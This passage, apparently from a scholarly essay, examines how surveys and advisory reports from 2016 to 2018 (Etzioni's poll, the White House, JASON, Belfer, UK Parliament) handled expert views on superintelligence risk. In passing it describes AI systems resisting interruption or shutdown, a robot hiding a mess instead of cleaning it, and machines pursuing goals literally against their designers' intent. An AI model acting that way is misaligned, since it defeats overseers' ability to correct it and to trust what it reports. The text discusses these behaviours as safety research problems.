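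His article appeared in MIT Technology Review in September 2016 under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", but he had asked the Fellows only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. He treated "more than 25 years" as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and combined those answers with the "never" answers, which let him count 92.5 per cent of respondents as unworried.

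Etzioni chose the 25-year horizon himself, and the poll did not ask how long preparations would take. If a Fellow expected superintelligence in 2045 and thought it would probably kill everyone, that Fellow's answer would have counted as evidence that experts saw no threat.

### The polls on one timescale

In Etzioni's March 2016 poll, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. The typical respondent among Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2050, and so must have given it less than an even chance by 2041. That respondent also gave superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of following within 30 years. Multiplying the two gives a chance of less than 25 per cent that superintelligence would exist by 2041. Someone with these views would have chosen "more than 25 years", or possibly "never", from Etzioni's four answers.

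The same is true of all 170 respondents, AGI enthusiasts included. They gave high-level machine intelligence about an even chance by 2041 and superintelligence a 75 per cent chance of following within 30 years. Together, these figures imply at most about a 38 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2041. This estimate is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions, which may have come from different people. Still, Etzioni's main result is what one would expect from Müller and Bostrom's figures.

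The same opinion can look different in the two polls. Müller and Bostrom asked for probabilities, so a respondent could report a 20 per cent chance of something happening soon. Etzioni asked for a single best guess, so the same respondent would have had to tick "more than 25 years" and could not mention the 20 per cent. For a government deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe, the small chance may matter more than the best guess.

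If the polls disagree, it is about whether superintelligence will ever be achieved. A quarter of Etzioni's Fellows answered that it never would be, an option that Müller and Bostrom had not offered for superintelligence. The most-cited authors in their poll left a 50 per cent chance that it would take more than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence or not come at all, which is consistent with many of them rejecting it outright. About 18 per cent of all their respondents also ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence. So both polls found a substantial minority who rejected the idea altogether, and a majority who thought that it would happen but not soon.

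Neither poll asked the researchers about orthogonality or instrumental convergence, Bostrom's reasons for expecting danger.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni used that answer as evidence that experts were not worried. Russell and Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had designed a worse survey than Bostrom's and then misread the results. They pointed out that Bostrom had written that the dates in his own survey were probably too early, so by Etzioni's method he too would count as someone who saw no threat. They suggested that Etzioni could just as well have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

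They also asked whether people should ignore a catastrophic risk simply because most experts think it is more than 25 years away, and gave climate change as an example of a risk that nobody should ignore for that reason. This counts against dismissing risks beyond a fixed horizon, but it does not address Ng's objection that nobody could usefully work on the problem yet.

Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's poll but described Bostrom's too favourably. They wrote that he had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They did not mention that only 29 people in this group had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15. They also combined "on balance bad" outcomes with existential catastrophe, to which the group gave an average probability of 8 per cent. Dafoe was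 not neutral either, since Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute listed him as a research associate.

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting, in his article, an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had already accepted an apology by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but thought the previous month's White House report had eased this concern somewhat. He defended his poll as "unique data" and said that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, but he did not explain how a question about dates could show what experts thought about danger. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

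Etzioni's view was milder than his headline. The news site Inverse quoted him as calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more. He and Bostrom therefore disagreed less about whether superintelligence could be dangerous than about how early to start working on the danger, and neither had polled researchers about when to start.

### A survey about worries

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) took a different approach to surveying AI researchers and received 4,260 replies, many times more than either of the earlier polls. It published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as if they had privileged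 knowledge of the future, hides the variety of their opinions and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, had declined to take part in one of AI Impacts' surveys for a similar reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

The UCL team asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The team classed 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers as concerning existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9 and misinformation with 8.8. O'Donovan and colleagues called this a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term dangers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam wrote that the survey "suggests not".

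The 3.4 per cent figure counts only the researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry, so it is weak evidence of how many take the risk seriously. Far more researchers were concerned about misinformation than put it first. Only 8.8 per cent named it as their greatest worry, but the team also gave the same researchers a list of possible harms and let them choose as many as they liked. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77 per cent chose misinformation and fake news.

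The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team put "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and human "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk would give up to 8.4 per cent, nearly as much as misinformation. The true total may be lower, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some worries about control concern today's AI systems. Karanam acknowledged that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

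Self-selection was at least as serious a problem here as in the earlier polls. The team invited 99,516 people and reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 who began the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3 per cent of those invited, finished it. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

The UCL question is still useful for learning which problems researchers would put first, which are mostly harms that people cause with AI, but it cannot replace a question about probability. A researcher might expect superintelligence in 2060, give it a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and worry most about fake news. Müller and Bostrom would have recorded the one in ten chance, Etzioni would have counted the 2060 forecast as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and the UCL team would have recorded a concern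 about misinformation.

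## Two reports to the US government, 2016 and 2017

On 12 October 2016, a few weeks after Etzioni's article appeared, the National Science and Technology Council published the White House report on AI. Three months later the Pentagon received *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, historically in secret. The Council and JASON both thought that superintelligence should have little effect on what the government did next, and both relied on AI researchers for this view. But the Council also had an argument that would hold even if the researchers were wrong about the danger.

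### What the White House heard

A subcommittee of officials from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, wrote the White House report. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who was then deputy US chief technology officer, chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

To gather opinions, the White House science office held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July 2016, on law, social good, the future of AI, safety and control, and economics. More than 2,000 people attended. Universities co-hosted four of the workshops, and AAAI co-hosted the one on social good with a consortium of computing researchers. The office also published a request for information, which anyone could answer, and received 161 responses.

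MIRI submitted two of the 161 responses and later published extracts from more than a dozen. It chose responses about safety or the long term, so the extracts can't show how opinion divided across all 161, but they show some of the material available to the committee.

The professional societies were dismissive of superintelligence. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. He added that "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" had reinforced the idea in the media. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts" and said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come.

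These remarks about who was speaking are boundary work in Gieryn's sense, but Smith also gave a proper reason for doubt. He thought the victories of IBM's Watson over quiz-show champions and DeepMind's AlphaGo over champions at the board game Go had misled people into believing that machines had general intelligence. He still wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering and to consider slowing some automated decisions so that people could oversee them. He also admitted that it was unclear how to build moral values into a machine.

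Groups with less technical knowledge went further. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day, for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become conscious and develop a will of their own. Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's main submission, explicitly rejected that idea. He worried that machines would pursue their programmed goals "all too well", when those goals were not quite what people had intended.

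Some builders sided with Soares. Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher at OpenAI, wrote that over the very long term people would need AI systems that share their users' values. He suggested that public money could help researchers tackle this before serious problems occurred. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The philosopher Huw Price reminded the White House that Good had once tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to Britain, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "mega-Keynes". But he warned that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might do that much harm instead.

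MIRI asked for surprisingly little. Soares wanted researchers in machine learning, program verification and the mathematics of agents to work together to eventually give strong guarantees about how advanced systems would behave. He also wanted incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing. But he advised against broad regulation, because experts were very uncertain about the future and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime.

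In the other submission, MIRI's Andrew Critch wrote about the training of scientists. Machine learning had advanced quickly because researchers had learned to build something and see what happened. Critch thought this would be a terrible way to build the first superintelligent machine. He wanted researchers to acquire the "security mindset" of people who protect computer networks and spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

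### How the committee sorted the opinions

The committee gave superintelligence about half a page. It explained the intelligence explosion clearly and described a "dystopian vision" in which people lose control of the machines and perhaps die out. It connected this vision with science fiction writers and "some influential industry leaders". It attributed the "more positive view", in which machines become safe and ethical teammates, to "many researchers".

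This makes it look as if researchers were on one side and businessmen and novelists on the other. Goodfellow's response and Russell's career gave the committee evidence that this was wrong. The committee did not mention Bostrom in the passage, writing instead that "people have long speculated" about machines more intelligent than humans. It named him only later, as the co-author of a survey.

The two views also overlap. The researchers with the positive view expected people to design machines to operate safely, which is what Bostrom and Soares hoped for. The two sides disagreed about how hard this would be, which the committee did not discuss at this point.

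It also left out the reason for thinking that superintelligent machines would be dangerous, which made the dystopia sound like the plot of a film. In the committee's version, the machines become too clever to understand or control, they run many critical systems, and havoc may follow. The committee left out Bostrom's claims about goals, although it had received them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, had quoted Russell's point that a machine that is excellent at maximising can still make terrible decisions if it maximises the wrong thing. Aguirre compared this to the story of King Midas, who got precisely what he had asked for.

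The committee seems mostly to have repeated a distinction that the AI profession had already drawn, and there is little sign that it meant to belittle anyone. On page 23, its report lists a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico, alongside the AAAI and Stanford panels, as an occasion when AI experts met to predict the future of their field. The report also discusses *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere about how to prevent AI systems from behaving in unintended ways.

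### "Very unlikely" within 20 years

The report opens with a letter from John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer. They wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence in the next 20 years, or by late 2036. But on page 23 the committee cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more.

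These statements are logically compatible, because a respondent could think that human-level AI was very unlikely by 2036 and as likely as not by 2040. But the survey's other figures make it implausible that the typical respondent thought this. If the probability rises evenly between the median dates for a 10 per cent chance (2022) and a 50 per cent chance (2040), it reaches about 41 per cent in 2036. The same calculation gives about 28 per cent for the most-cited authors, whose dates were later. Most people wouldn't call either figure "very unlikely".

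The committee did not endorse the survey. It described the predictions as highly uncertain and cited the survey as an example of something worth repeating over the years to see how opinion changed. But then the basis for the forecast in its letter is unclear. The committee appealed to a consensus of the "private-sector expert community" that General AI was at least decades away, and cited no poll or panel for it. In the attached footnote, it wrote that expert estimates for AGI ranged from 2030 to centuries from now. Since 2030 was only 14 years away, some experts must have disagreed with the consensus, and the committee did not estimate how many.

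The committee called the experts "private-sector", although they were largely academics. It probably meant people outside the federal government, since it also used the term for the workshops' co-hosts, one of which was the University of Washington, a public university.

The committee's better evidence was the record of past predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but they took 40 years. The committee warned that it was "tempting but incorrect" to see a machine do one task well and imagine it doing everything else. It also based some of its scepticism about timing on a review of 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012, most of which had put General AI no more than 20 years away. MIRI, the group most worried about superintelligence, noted that this review was one of its own papers.

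In the same footnote, however, the committee reported a large study of past technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips". This is a problem for Holdren and Smith because, if it is right, nobody should be confident either that General AI will arrive by 2036 or that it won't. Recent experience should also have made the committee wary of answering that "no" is usually the safer guess about any particular breakthrough. Between 2011 and 2015 the best error rate on a well-known image recognition test fell from 26 per cent to 3.5 per cent, below the human rate of 5 per cent, and the committee wrote that the pace of improvement had "surprised AI experts".

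The researchers who advised the government also wanted it to spend more. They told officials that there was "no clear path toward General AI" and asked for sustained funding, mentioning the "AI winter". It was convenient for them to believe that AI was promising enough to deserve money but too limited to need much regulation. That is a reason to check what they said, but not to think it false. In 2016 it was probably an honest description of what they knew.

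### The same-policy argument

The committee also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. This argument does not depend on what most researchers think about the danger.

The reasoning is simple decision theory. If one policy is best whether or not superintelligence is a real threat, the probability of the threat makes no difference to what the government should do. Officials then don't have to choose between Bostrom and Etzioni, or ask which of them has more support among experts. The committee thought the best policy was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

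MIRI's reaction is good evidence for the argument. MIRI called the committee's recommendations on AGI reasonable, and Soares had advised against broad regulation before the committee did. If even the people most afraid of superintelligence didn't have a very different policy to propose, their fears can't have mattered much to policy in 2016.

For the argument to be true more generally, work on present problems has to prepare people for the later ones. Bostrom's own submission suggests that much of it would. He recommended four "shovel ready" research topics:

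- how to keep a learning system behaving as intended when people can rarely check its work
- how to make sure that a system doesn't resist when people interrupt it
- how to stop a system from causing harm by taking its objective literally
- how to work out what users want without asking them, even when they aren't fully rational

These are useful for ordinary machines as well. In its response to the White House, Google's research company X gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. A household would want to prevent this regardless of its views on superintelligence. But Critch's submission shows that the overlap is limited. If a cleaning robot cheats, its makers can fix it and try again, so they may never need to learn how to get a system right the first time. Someone who took fears about superintelligence seriously would therefore fund some research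 that looks wasteful to everyone else.

The government also needs enough warning to change course. The committee recommended that officials monitor AI at home and abroad for milestones, and it asked researchers what these might be. Some suggested a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that replaced several specialised ones, or a system that could apply what it had learned to new tasks. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

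By about 2023 large language models could do all the language tasks with one general method, while robots still couldn't clean a house. An official watching the list would have had to decide which milestones mattered, since some had been reached and others were still distant. Most basic AI research was public when the committee wrote, but it foresaw that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. It recommended that industry keep the government informed, but the recommendation was not binding.

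The argument is weakest on speed. The committee recommended a steady increase in spending on basic and long-term AI research, and expected more funding to produce "faster progress on AI". Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said at a workshop in New York that his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. Seeking faster progress makes sense if the fears are unjustified. But if control will take decades to work out, as Bostrom and Muehlhauser believed, faster progress leaves less time to do it. Someone who shared their fears might want to speed up only the work on control. They might still favour faster American progress if they thought a less careful country would otherwise get there first, but the committee did not make the case for this.

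The claim is also limited to the near and medium term, so it depends after all on when General AI is expected. An official who expected human-level machines in ten years could hardly say that it made no difference whether they were dangerous. The argument was fairly good in 2016 for anyone who accepted that General AI was decades away, but it would weaken as General AI came closer. The committee did not suggest when the government should reconsider it.

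President Obama gave a similar account in an interview with Wired the same month. He had the impression from his science advisers that general AI was "still a reasonably long way away", and he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he had also spoken to Musk, and saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out".

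Obama deferred to his advisers about when general AI would arrive. The rest was his own judgment, including the assumption that it would approach slowly and visibly enough for a later generation to respond. His advisers could not have vouched for that assumption, and Musk and Bostrom doubted it. Obama had heard the warning and allowed for it with benchmarks, which suggests he did not think it was science fiction.

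### What JASON told the Pentagon

The Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON to explain recent advances in AI, how they related to possible advances in AGI, and which basic research the military should support. Most of the report is a technical account of neural networks, with an appendix on the mathematics of training them. It covers existential risk in about a page near the beginning.

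JASON started from an unusual definition of AI. It acknowledged that people loosely define AI as intelligence exhibited by machines, but for practical purposes it defined AI as the research "practiced by computer scientists" who identify with certain academic specialties, such as computer vision, robotics or language processing. This definition is convenient for deciding which grants count as AI research, but unhelpful for deciding who knows about AI, because no philosopher or physicist counts as working on AI, however much they know about it.

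JASON counted AGI as a very small part of AI. It wrote that AGI was far better known among "futurists, science fiction writers, and the public" than its small size and limited progress justified. In a footnote, it cited a Wikipedia article for a definition of AGI and quoted the article on the subject's importance to science fiction writers and futurists.

JASON wrote that, to most computer scientists, the existential threats people attribute to AI "seem at best uninformed".

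#### The evidence for "most computer scientists"

JASON cited no survey for this. Its only support was the Stanford panel's sentence that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind. But the panel had 17 members, did not claim to speak for most computer scientists, and did not address whether people who worried about the longer term were uninformed. Two months before JASON reported, Dafoe and Russell had argued in MIT Technology Review that many leading researchers were worried, and they did cite survey figures, though from only 29 people.

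JASON may have been relying on what it heard in its briefings. Over three days in June and July 2016, 17 people gave it presentations. Nine came from universities, including Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Seven came from government, mostly from the Pentagon or military research bodies, and the other was Peter Norvig of Google. None was a philosopher, and none came from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. The group was well placed to describe the state of the technology and could have told JASON what their colleagues tended to think, but presentations from 17 people, several of them administrators, were no substitute for a poll.

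One of them was Russell, whose subject was "Prospects for General Intelligence". JASON therefore met at least one prominent and clearly informed computer scientist who thought the danger was real. It later described with approval a system that Russell and his colleagues had built to help detect underground nuclear tests, and expected the system to miss about 60 per cent fewer tests than the existing method. But in the passage on existential threats, JASON named only Hawking and Musk.

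JASON treated an open letter on AI from January 2015 in the same way. It described the signatories as "luminaries including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk". But the Pentagon, which sponsored the study, had mentioned the letter in its instructions to JASON and written that "many leading AI researchers" had expressed concern, along with scientists from other fields. JASON reprinted those instructions in an appendix, but its own description of who was worried was less accurate.

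The Pentagon, citing the letter, had asked whether people could trust AI systems to do what their designers want. JASON answered that methods for checking this were immature. Elsewhere it explained that neural networks can fail in ways that people have very little intuition for. Soares had similarly told the White House that the most successful techniques in machine learning were poorly understood. So JASON accepted one of the main reasons for concern about advanced AI but dismissed the concern.

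#### JASON's technical argument

Besides citing the supposed opinion of most computer scientists, JASON supported its view by arguing that AI was advancing quickly at specific tasks but that AGI was not advancing with it. It considered the military's "autonomous" weapons "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. JASON pointed out that a person is autonomous in choosing their own goals, while a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it follows complicated rules without supervision.

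The report also had a good example of how people overestimate machines. In 1997, a New York Times article on the game of Go suggested that if a computer ever beat a human champion, artificial intelligence would be becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining neural networks with a massive search through possible moves, but it could only play Go. Anyone who took the article seriously would have wrongly concluded that general intelligence had arrived.

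Builders are well qualified to make this kind of argument, and it is relevant to the first step of the superintelligence argument. But JASON also gave reasons not to extend it far into the future. It described the success of neural networks as unforeseen and noted that they had long been "a backwater of AI". It was appropriately cautious when it listed the approaches it didn't expect to advance soon, calling the list its "collective (if subjective) judgment" and admitting that any of them might revive. It did not apply the same caution to AGI, and treated the field's small size as a reason to disregard the fears.

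JASON was also unsure where AI ended and AGI began. It gave the example of a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player. A computer could already identify the player, but it couldn't discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's bag. JASON thought that a large enough collection of data about human activities might let neural networks do this too. Models trained on huge collections of text and images now answer such questions routinely. JASON's guess was perceptive, but it is hard to reconcile with its claim that the new methods might affect AGI "only modestly".

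Its advice on spending was more defensible. JASON recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI research "modest" and put more into systems that help people do their jobs. A department with a limited budget can reasonably choose this without deciding whether superintelligence would be dangerous. The White House committee had reached a similar conclusion, and it did not describe anyone as uninformed.

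#### How the claim grew

The Stanford panel had found only that AI was not an imminent threat. JASON used this finding to support a much stronger claim, and those who reported on JASON's work made the claim stronger still. The Federation of American Scientists, which first publicised JASON's report, commented that sentient machines and robot revolts were far over the horizon and "may be permanently in the realm of fiction". JASON had written about machines with long-term goals, which need not be sentient.

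Motherboard then published *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. JASON hadn't quite said this, and the Stanford panel certainly hadn't. An official who read only the headline would have thought scientists had investigated the long-term danger and ruled it out, but the original finding was about the near future.

### The Belfer Center study

In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published another study of AI and national security, which Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote for the director of IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. The Washington Times (2017) described them as AI experts and reported their statement that "speculative but plausible" hypotheses suggest that General AI, and especially superintelligence, could pose an existential threat to humanity.

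The White House committee had also called the longer-term risks "speculative" as part of its case for attending to current problems first. Allen and Chan used the same word but added that the hypotheses were plausible. A hypothesis can be both, since "speculative" means that there is little direct evidence for it. That was true of any claim about machines that didn't yet exist, including the claim that they would be safe. JASON had inferred directly from the lack of evidence that the people who were worried didn't know what they were talking about.

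The 132-page Belfer study was not mainly about superintelligence. It discussed near-term weapons at length, and The Washington Times also picked out its warnings about robot assassins, driverless car bombs and swarms of small explosive drones. Still, the study took the larger danger of superintelligence seriously. It and JASON's report advised the same government within about six months of each other, and the technology hardly changed in between.

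Congress later received a forecast closer to the White House committee's. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), which shares its title with the Belfer study, says that experts "generally agree" that General AI is "many decades" away. The White House committee had said "at least decades", with a footnote on how much the experts disagreed.

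## Evidence from both camps in the UK Parliament and the EU expert group

A committee of British MPs published a report on AI on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House. The MPs had questioned a researcher from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and AAAI's representative at the same public hearing. Over the next three years, the House of Lords and a European Union expert group also drew on people from both sides. None of these three bodies excluded people who worried about superintelligence, so if their views had little effect, there must be another reason.

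### The MPs' hearing of May 2016

According to its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind, the London company that had built AlphaGo.

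The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the transcript of the first hearing, held on 24 May, includes six of the witnesses. Stephen Muggleton, a machine learning researcher at Imperial College, represented AAAI on the first panel. The other panelists were Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for the Royal Society, Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK. The second panel consisted of Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons.

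Most of the references to science fiction came from the MPs. Graham Stringer apologised before asking what he called the "Terminator" question, whether AI might get out of control even in the middle distance. Other members mentioned *Star Trek*, *Demolition Man* and a recent *Captain America* film, and the chair, Nicola Blackwood, closed the first session by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

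Buckingham thought it unwise to rule anything out over a very long period, but he worried that too much talk of science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth. He said "Terminator" was an awfully long way off. Muggleton answered, "Absolutely." Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime, because researchers did not know how to get there from current technology. When Stringer asked whether it might still happen later, Nelson replied that the future was hard to predict, and that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

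Jennings gave a builder's reason, which was about timing. Nelson claimed instead that people would be able to control very capable machines by regulating them. He gave no reason to think that regulators would know how, and a few minutes earlier he had agreed with Jennings that nobody yet knew how to verify systems that learn and adapt.

AAAI sent a joint written response with the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), a panel of senior computing researchers, after consulting members of both bodies. AAAI and UKCRC wrote that the danger was of AI "being too dumb rather than too smart", and that any threat from superintelligence was many decades away, if it existed at all. Their evidence was that computer hardware had improved exponentially for 50 years and machine intelligence had not. They were more concerned that people would see AlphaGo win at Go and overestimate how much everyday AI systems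 understood.

The point about hardware is a good reply to anyone who, like Kurzweil, predicts AI by extrapolating the speed of computers. But as Selman pointed out, neural networks had recently started to work partly because computers had become much faster. Decades of slow progress were therefore compatible with a sudden improvement. AAAI and UKCRC also wrote that work on methods for verifying AI systems was "still very much in its infancy", and that it was critical to have such methods before deploying the systems. They were much less confident that people could check what a complicated machine would do than that superintelligence was remote.

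Cotton-Barratt began by deferring to AI researchers. When Blackwood asked him how close general-purpose machines were, he cited surveys in which the average AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He suspected that people who chose to work in the field might be optimistic about it, but he said that "they know the technology better than outsiders" and that the committee should take their judgment seriously.

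This is hard to reconcile with what Jennings had told the MPs. Someone aged 40 at the hearing would be between 64 and 74 in the years the surveys indicated. Jennings and the surveys do not strictly contradict each other, because human-level AI need not behave like the machines in *Terminator*, but a listener who heard only Jennings would have thought the subject was one for later generations. The researcher from the worried institute had reported the profession's opinion more fully than the profession's representatives did. Blackwood repeated the researcher's 10 per cent figure to Moyes, who said he had no idea about general AI because it was not his area of expertise.

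Blackwood also asked whether it was too early to work on ways of checking that a learning system would keep doing what it was supposed to do. Cotton-Barratt said that for most technologies it would be, since research gets easier once there is something to test, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme. He conceded much of Ng's objection that it was too early for useful work, but argued that the stakes justified starting while the work was still harder.

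He told the MPs that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write them. He said they should support research and make rules for present systems that would still work if the systems became far more capable. Reasonable people disagreed about whether it would be easy or hard to make machines act in line with human interests, but he did not think anyone should assume it would be easy.

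Muggleton wanted AI systems that could communicate their reasoning, and Cotton-Barratt told the MPs that he "absolutely" supported this. Muggleton complained that after AlphaGo beat a champion, only the human who had lost could explain the game. The two would probably have disagreed about what to do when a system fails. Muggleton's method was to find the exact point of failure and retrain the system, since learning systems can learn from their errors. This works as long as people notice the error and can correct it, but the superintelligence argument is about a case in which they might be unable to correct it.

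### What the MPs used

The MPs did not dismiss the worry as science fiction, and early in their report they quoted a warning from "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" that doing so could be "our worst mistake ever". One of the others was Stuart Russell, whose name appears only in the footnote. This supports Galanos's view that famous outsiders got the subject into official documents. But the MPs did not return to the warning in their chapter on ethics and law.

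The MPs' working definition of AI made general AI easy to leave out. It described software "that specializes in a single area or task", so general AI would not count as AI. The MPs took the definition from *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, evidence that Karran (2016) submitted on behalf of Transpolitica, a futurist think tank. The definition was meant to describe AI as it was then, and it was reasonable for that purpose.

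The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited Cotton-Barratt more often than Muggleton in its chapter on ethics and law. It used AAAI's demand that people be able to test and prove the safety of systems before deploying them, and Muggleton's idea of finding faults and retraining. It also used Cotton-Barratt's remark that nobody really knew how AlphaGo had outplayed the best human, his support for transparency, and his thoughts about the privacy of medical records. It left out the surveys he had described, his warning against assuming that alignment would be easy, and AAAI's line about machines being too dumb rather than too smart. The committee therefore drew on what both camps had said about present systems and did not side with either on superintelligence.

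Cotton-Barratt told the MPs that human-level AI could transform society, and that "even if it is still some decades off, it deserves attention". The committee wrote that the ethical and legal issues deserved attention now, and cited his answer in a footnote. But it replaced his argument about human-level AI with two others, that driverless cars and medical computers had already arrived and that the same issues would come up in other fields.

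The committee's main recommendation was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Its members would include experts in philosophy, law and social science as well as computer scientists and engineers. The commission would set out principles and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's "progression". The committee thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field.

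This was close to what the existential-risk researchers had requested. The Oxford Martin School (2016) reported that the Future of Humanity Institute had proposed a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, companies and ministries. In joint evidence with the Cambridge centre and two other groups, the institute had compared this to Britain's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the 1980s, which put a philosopher, Mary Warnock, in charge of advising on a new technology. Jennings had also recommended the Warnock inquiry as a model, and the innovation charity Nesta had called for a commission of its own design. The recommendation therefore suited both the researchers who feared superintelligence and several people who did not.

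The Future of Humanity Institute publicised the committee's use of its work, including a paper by its researcher Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau on how to let people interrupt a learning system without the system learning to prevent it. The MPs had described this as a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford academics. The paper, a collaboration between a leading AI company and Bostrom's institute, directly addresses the fourth step of the superintelligence argument, that machines will resist being shut down, but the committee presented it as an example of progress in verifying software.

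Tania Mathias, interim chair by the time the committee reported, told the public that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). Tech Monitor reported that the Turing Institute offered to take a leading role in exploring the ethics of AI. The government responded in January 2017 and announced several new bodies for AI and data over the following year, but none was quite the commission the MPs had asked for.

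### The House of Lords and "mundane" risks

The House of Lords appointed its own committee on AI in June 2017, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones. Its members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Members visited DeepMind and met academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, who study the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

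In the summary of *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that it had discussed the prospect of superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human abilities, but believed that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It considered many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality".

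The peers cited Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, for the statement that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. They also reported that witnesses thought superintelligence remote and feared that it was distracting people from more immediate problems. For this they cited Toby Walsh, a researcher who builds AI systems, and John Naughton, an emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology who is known for writing about the subject. On this point, then, they trusted an informed commentator as well as a practitioner. They did not cite Bostrom in either place.

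These witnesses claimed less than the peers concluded. They said that superintelligence was far off and that nearer problems deserved attention first. The peers wrote that the real risks were mundane, which suggests that the remote one was not real. A danger can be both remote and real, and the peers gave no argument in the summary that this one was neither near nor real. The inquiry's scope may explain the wording better than any view about evidence. The peers had decided to use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless they said otherwise, because those systems were likely to affect people most. A committee advising on schools, hospitals and data could reasonably limit its scope in this way.

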